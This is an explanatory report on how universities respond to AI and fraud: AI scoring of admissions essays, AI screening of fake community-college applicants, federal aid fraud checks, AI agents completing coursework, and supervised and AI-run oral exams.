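Virginia Tech adapted by using AI to help score application essays. It received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third settled any difference of more than four points. For the following year, the university introduced a process in which one person and one AI reader score each essay (Virginia Tech, 2025). If their scores differ by more than two points, another person reads the essay. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the AI score as a way to confirm the human one, and staff still make every admissions decision.

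If each applicant writes four short essays and a person needs two minutes to read each one, reading them all once takes about 7,700 hours. Software that does one of the two readings would save that time, minus the time spent on extra readings when the scores differ. If a fifth of the essays needed another reader, the saving would be about 6,100 hours.

The university expected to announce decisions in late January, a month sooner than usual, according to Fortune (2025). It also moved its early application deadline from November 15 to November 1, so if the forecast held, an applicant who applied at the deadline would wait only about two weeks less than before.

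Whether the lower threshold for calling in another person is stricter in practice depends on how the AI reader behaves. A program that gave every essay a 7 would be within two points of any human score from 5 to 9, so it would rarely trigger another reading, but it would add no information. Virginia Tech's researchers presumably did much better than that. COWC's *College Admissions News* reports that they tried several kinds of model before choosing a majority-vote method, and that the university removes applicants' personal details before anyone reads the essays. Virginia Tech says it tested the AI reader for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement gives no figures.

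The closest published evidence comes from *Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Personal Qualities in College Admissions* (2023), by Benjamin Lira and colleagues, including Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads the Virginia Tech team. The researchers trained a model on essays that people had scored for qualities such as leadership, then applied it to more than 300,000 applications. The model's scores were similar to the human ones across demographic groups and helped predict who would graduate.

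Those essays all predate ChatGPT, so the study can't show how an AI reader scores AI-written essays. Walter Laurito and colleagues found in *AI–AI Bias* (2025) that language models choosing between two descriptions of the same thing chose the AI-written one more often than people did. An AI reader with the same bias would give higher scores to applicants who used a chatbot. Virginia Tech could easily check this by having a chatbot rewrite old essays that two people had already scored, then seeing whether the AI reader's scores rise more than human readers' scores.

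Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Caltech as another university that uses AI in admissions. Applicants who submit a research project answer an AI interviewer's questions about it on video, and faculty review the recording. The interview resembles the video that STOC requires from authors. It tests whether applicants understand their project, which an essay no longer shows, but so far the interview has only been described, and there is no measurement of how well it works.

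### Fake students who claim financial aid

American community colleges are public and admit almost anyone who applies. This helps people who couldn't get into a selective university, but it also makes fraud easier. A fraudster applies under an invented or stolen identity, enrolls in online classes, claims a grant for living expenses and disappears. Gerut (2025), in *AI tracked down nearly 80,000 ‘ghost students’*, describes scammers sending colleges thousands of applications within minutes.

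California, which has 116 community colleges, has the best data on fake applicants. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) reports that officials suspected about 20% of applicants were fraudulent in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. An Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025) counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrollments, or nearly one for every five fraudulent applications.

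The stolen money is less than 1% of the aid that California's community college students receive, but fake students also take places in classes. At Southwestern College, near San Diego, aid goes out in the third week of the semester. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers there have spent the first weeks identifying bots so that they can remove them before the payment and give the places to students who were crowded out.

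The state and the federal government have added several checks since 2024.

| Check | Start | Reported effect | Real people stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional identity check in California | Early 2024 | Confirmed fraudulent applications halved in two weeks | No figure |
| AI screening at most California colleges | Mostly summer 2025 | Losses fell from over $2.5 million a month to about $500,000 | No figure |
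| Federal screening of aid forms | April 2026 | Over 53,000 forms rejected by July | Aid data five to six weeks late at some universities |
| Compulsory identity check in California | August 2026 | No figure | No figure |

The result for the optional identity check comes from *Fraud Prevention*, by the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office. The before-and-after measurement covers two weeks, which is too short to show whether the effect lasted. A year later, the suspected share of fake applicants was higher than ever. Fraudsters had had time to find other ways in, and they could skip the check because it was optional.

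AI screening has a longer record. The software looks for signs of fraud such as a foreign internet address or a phone number that another applicant has used. Gerut quotes the head of N2N, which makes the most widely used product, as saying that fraudsters fill in as little of the form as they can, while real students list all their old schools and addresses. In an early count, the program flagged 79,016 of more than half a million applications. The share flagged ranged from 7.6% in the Santa Barbara district to 65.3% in the small Lassen district.

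Local News Matters (2026) puts the losses at more than $13 million from January to May 2025 and about $500,000 a month since many colleges began using AI that summer. The software may not explain the whole drop, because the state also improved the filter on its application portal and colleges checked suspicious students by video call. In the Sacramento area's Los Rios district, the share of suspect applications fell from 64% to 12% in a year, and a spokesperson said it was hard to tell which measure had caused the decline.

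The recent losses may also turn out to be higher, because a college can take months to discover a fraud, and undiscovered fraud is not counted. Researchers could compare the colleges that use N2N's software, about two-thirds of the total, with the others if the state had not blacked out the colleges' names in the data it released.

Some of the worst fraud has exploited exemptions for vulnerable students. The Los Angeles district let homeless people apply without an address and soon had thousands of applicants who claimed to be homeless. Other scammers said they were under 18 to avoid ID.me, the main identity service, which accepts only adults. Removing the exemptions would shut out real homeless people and real 17-year-olds, so it is better to offer them a different way to prove who they are.

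California's compulsory identity check is a form of insulation. In *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification*, Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward (2026) explain that since August 11, 2026, applications have reached colleges only after someone has verified the applicant's identity. Adults can do this online, schools and state agencies can confirm minors' identities by sharing data, and anyone who can't use these routes can go to a college in person. Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward ask colleges to report problems with access but not to count the people who give up, although the state will need that number to judge the policy.

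As fraud declines, real applications make up a larger share of those flagged as fake. Suppose a program catches 95% of fake applications and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If 340 of 1,000 applications are fake, it flags 323 fakes and 13 real people, so about 4% of those flagged are real. If only 120 are fake, it flags 114 fakes and 18 real people, or about 13%. College staff who still assumed that flagged applicants were frauds, as almost all were during the worst months, would be wrong much more often.

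California also considered an application fee of up to $10. At $10, the 1.2 million false applications in 2024 would have cost fraudsters $12 million, a substantial sum compared with the roughly $30 million they have stolen since the start of that year. The fee would also have discouraged some real applicants, as tribunal fees did in Britain. The state dropped the idea once losses fell.

### The federal screening

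The federal government now checks the form that students across the country use to apply for aid. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out four levels of risk:

1. Low-risk applicants notice nothing.
2. Moderate-risk applicants also continue as normal, but their college receives a note and may decide to check them.
3. High-risk applicants have to show an identity document and take a live picture with a phone or tablet, all in one sitting. If they fail or don't finish, the government rejects the form.
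4. Highest-risk applicants get a rejection without the chance to verify their identity online.

Anyone rejected can prove their identity to a college's financial aid office, which can override the decision. Because the system triages applicants, most honest ones lose no time. Forms submitted before the system existed were also screened, and about 300,000 were selected for identity checks by colleges. Those students couldn't use the quick camera check because they had already finished the form.

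Carrasco's *ED Hosts Summit Focused on Combatting Fraud in Student Aid Programs* reports that by July 2026 the government had rejected more than 53,000 federal student aid forms and put the savings at $212 million. That is about $4,000 per form, and it counts every rejected form as a fraud that would have succeeded. Aaron Lemon-Strauss, who runs the federal aid form, said his agency was "comfortable" with how often colleges override its decisions, but gave no rate. A published rate would give a minimum for the number of mistaken rejections, since it would miss real students who never contacted a college. NASFAA's *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool* reports the concern that colleges can't tell from a rejected form whether the applicant is a real student.

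California State University, a system of four-year universities, received some students' federal aid data five to six weeks late in 2026, and its officials blamed new fraud checks. In August some students still didn't know how much aid they would get, days before classes began. Lost Coast Outpost's *Some Cal State Students Got Financial Aid Decisions a Lot Later* (2026) says the number affected is unknown, but students who had applied by March 2 were not affected. Campuses kept students enrolled while they waited for aid, and the system's student association didn't consider the problem widespread.

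Some fraudsters get past all of this by completing one or two courses like ordinary students, then signing up for a full load the next semester and disappearing when the larger payment arrives. *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* (O'Connor and McWhinney, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a district near San Diego had moved some online classes into classrooms because of a suspected fraud ring. This should stop fraudsters in other countries, but it is also hard on students who chose online classes because they work during the day.

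### Software that takes the course

Fake students can already use software to complete introductory discussion posts and other early assignments so that they aren't dropped, according to a faculty leader quoted in an SFGATE article that Government Technology republished. Real students can use similar software to avoid the work. In 2025 AI companies released web browsers with agents that can open a course page, read the material and answer the quiz. When a user posted a video of one of them, Perplexity's Comet, completing an online course, the company's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this." Identity checks at enrollment don't prevent this kind of cheating, because these students enroll under their own names.

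In *A Real-World Test of Artificial Intelligence Infiltration of a University Examinations System* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues tested how well the University of Reading, in England, could spot AI-written exam answers. They submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised online exams under the names of 33 fictitious psychology students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions, and the fictitious students' grades averaged half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, and detection software makes too many errors to establish whether AI wrote an answer, as the dispute over AI-written court complaints showed.

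The University of Sydney has responded by dividing assessments into two kinds, secure and open. Secure assessments are supervised and include written exams, practical tests and orals. Teachers decide whether students may use AI in them. Open assessments cover everything else, and since 2025 students have been allowed to use AI in them by default. A ban on AI in work done at home would mostly disadvantage the students who obeyed it. Secure assessments are spread across a degree, so students have to demonstrate the important skills in person at some point, but not in every assignment.

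The secure half of Sydney's scheme insulates assessment from AI, while the open half adapts to it by requiring teachers to set tasks that are still worth doing with AI and show students how to use it well. In *Talk Is Cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argue that changing the task works better than telling students which uses of AI are acceptable. Liu helped design Sydney's scheme, so he has an interest in it.

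How much the scheme protects a degree depends on how the university combines the marks. Suppose open work counts for 60% of a course and the supervised exam for 40%, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. A student whose agent scores 80% on the open work has 48 points before the exam and needs only two of its 40 points to pass. To prevent this, a university can require students to pass the supervised part separately, or use open work mainly for feedback.

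Supervision doesn't have to take much staff time. In a course with 600 students, a two-hour exam with one supervisor for every 50 students takes 24 hours of supervision. The exams have to be marked, but so would essays. Sydney also needs teachers to plan assessments together across a degree, and that time is harder to quantify. Public information about the scheme is mostly descriptive. A good measurement would follow students who did well on open work and compare their supervised exam results before and after the change.

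### Oral examinations

An oral exam makes it hard for students to pass off work they don't understand as their own. If each exam lasts 15 minutes, plus five to record the mark, examining 600 students takes 200 hours, as long as marking 600 essays at 20 minutes each. But examiners can't hold oral exams at home in the evenings, a second examiner doubles the staff time, and students who go first can tell the others what to expect.

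In *Oral Versus Written Assessments* (2012), Mark Huxham, Fiona Campbell and Jenny Westwood randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions orally or in writing. The oral group got clearly better marks, perhaps because students explained things better when they could talk, or because examiners were more generous face to face. Students tended to be more nervous about oral exams, though many thought them more useful. The researchers found no group that did worse because of the format, but with so few students they could easily have missed one.

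In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos at New York University used an AI voice agent to conduct an oral exam. Ipeirotis had noticed that some students who handed in polished work couldn't explain it in class. The agent questioned 36 students over nine days, for an average of 25 minutes each, first about their own projects and then about a case from the course. The exam cost about $15 in total, or 42 cents per student. One human examiner would have needed 15 hours, which at $25 an hour comes to about $10 per student.

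Three language models separately marked the transcript of each student's conversation, then read each other's assessments and revised their marks. The revised marks were within one point of each other on a 20-point scale for about 60% of the students. This figure measures agreement among the models rather than with a human marker, and some of the agreement may come from models changing their marks to match the others'. A stronger test would have two professors mark the same conversations without seeing the AI marks.

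About 70% of the students agreed that the exam tested what they really understood, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred it. The agent sometimes asked several questions at once. It was supposed to choose cases at random but kept choosing the same one, which would have helped later students if earlier ones had told them about it. Using an ordinary program to pick the case would fix this.

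A student who takes the 42-cent oral exam at home could have other software listen and suggest answers, so the exam is secure only if someone watches the student. One supervisor could probably watch several students at a time, which would still save most of an examiner's hours. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether students learned more or cheated less because they knew the exam was coming.

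### How fast universities should change

Aghnia argues in *Tempo conflict at the heart of AI in higher education* that universities are slow for good reasons. Fair decisions need a proper process, and standards have to be consistent from one year's students to the next. If a university rewrote its rules whenever a new AI model came out, two students could get the same grade for very different work. She also thinks universities can be too slow, so that staff and students make up their own rules and the official ones stop describing what people do.

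One reply is that much of this conflict comes from adding AI to courses that predate it. Aghnia cofounded the London School of Innovation, which has planned its teaching and assessment around AI from the start. A new school has no old exams to defend and no students halfway through a degree who enrolled under different rules. But she offers no results from the school, and she says this approach moves the tension between speed and trust without removing it. A new school still has to persuade employers that its degrees are credible, which takes years.

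Universities can choose rules that don't need constant revision. A requirement that students explain their work in a supervised room remains usable when the software improves, whereas a list of permitted AI tools may be out of date within months. A committee that meets twice a year therefore has time to get such a requirement right.
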